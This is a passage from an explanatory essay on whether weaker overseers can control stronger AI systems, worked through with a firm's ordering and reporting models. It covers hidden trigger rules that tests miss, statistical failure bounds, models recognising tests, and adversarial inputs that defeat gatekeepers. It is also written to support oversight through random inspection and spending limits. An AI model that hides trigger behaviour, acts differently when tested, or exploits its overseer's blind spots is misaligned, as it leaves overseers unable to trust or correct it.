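If the daily report were a form with three boxes and ten options for each, there would be only 1,000 possible reports, and the firm could test the ordering model on all of them. The theorem wouldn't apply, because the reports would have too little variety. But the reporting model could no longer report a flood in the warehouse unless someone had included that option.

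An equally capable judge can also make sense, because it might have different faults from the model it judges, or people might have better reasons to trust how it was trained. It would still be a separate component, and the theorem about fast filters would not apply to it.

Relying on the model's own judgment does not provide a guarantee either, because someone still has to establish that this judgment is good, and a weaker overseer may be no better at that than at filtering prompts. The argument against using a weak filter as the only safeguard is therefore much stronger than the argument against letting a weak component make any judgments.

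### Systems that pass the same tests

Suppose two ordering models respond identically to every report, except that the second orders 5,000 cartons whenever a report mentions both a strike and a heatwave. If none of the firm's test reports mentions both, no overseer can tell from the test results which model it has.

If reports differ on just 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible kinds, and 3,000 tests cover at most 0.3% of them. If the rule about strikes and heatwaves were in a short program, a person could find it by reading the code, but nobody can reliably find such a rule among a language model's billions of weights.

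The overseer can still estimate how often the model fails. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

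A model that fails in 0.1% of cases would pass all 3,000 trials only about 5% of the time, so passing them is good evidence of a lower failure rate. But the 95% confidence level is a property of the method, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.1%. That probability also depends on what the overseer knew before the trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If the firm writes 100 test reports and rewords each one 30 times, it nominally has 3,000 trials. But if rewording never changes the result, the firm learns no more from them than from 100 trials, and the limit is about 3%.

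The limit covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the ordering model fails whenever a report mentions both a strike and a heatwave, which happens in one ordinary report in 10,000. A set of 3,000 ordinary reports would miss the combination 74% of the time. The 0.1% limit would still be correct for ordinary reports, because the model fails on only 0.01% of them. But a reporting model that discovered the rule could make the ordering model fail every day by mentioning both events every day.

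In Pérez-Acle's simulations, random programs were easier to judge correctly than programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one whose status was known. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat each of eight gatekeepers, only the gatekeeper that ran them for their full time limit judged them correctly. The other seven were wrong at every time limit tested.

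A capable model can also make tests unrepresentative by recognising them and behaving differently. The firm can avoid this by inspecting real orders. If it picks 3,000 of the year's orders at random after the model has placed them, and can recognise a bad order, the limit of about 0.1% applies to all of that year's orders, but not to the next year's. The limit holds even if the model was trying to deceive the firm, because the model couldn't know which orders the firm would inspect.

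### From no guarantee to no control

These theorems leave open whether a weaker system can control a stronger one, because control doesn't require a guarantee. An overseer that reliably prevents nearly all bad orders has control even if nobody can rule out a future failure.

The lack of a guarantee means a lack of control only if the stronger system will find and use the cases its overseer gets wrong. This assumption is more plausible for a system that searches for such cases than for one that makes occasional mistakes. The theorems prove that these cases exist, but not how hard they are to find. Pérez-Acle used the gatekeepers' own code to build the programs that defeated them, and a real model might not have that code.

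An overseer can also limit the damage from the cases it misses. Suppose a program prevents the ordering model from spending more than $10,000 a week, and the overseer estimates from random inspections that the model spends badly in at most 0.1% of weeks. The expected loss is then at most $10 a week. If that estimate is wrong and the model wastes the full $10,000 every week, the firm loses $520,000 a year. Without the spending limit, the firm could not tell from a 0.1% failure rate how much one failure could cost.

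The spending limit, like the limit of 500 cartons, covers only what passes through the program. It would not stop an e-mail telling Brook what Arden charges, because sending one costs nothing.
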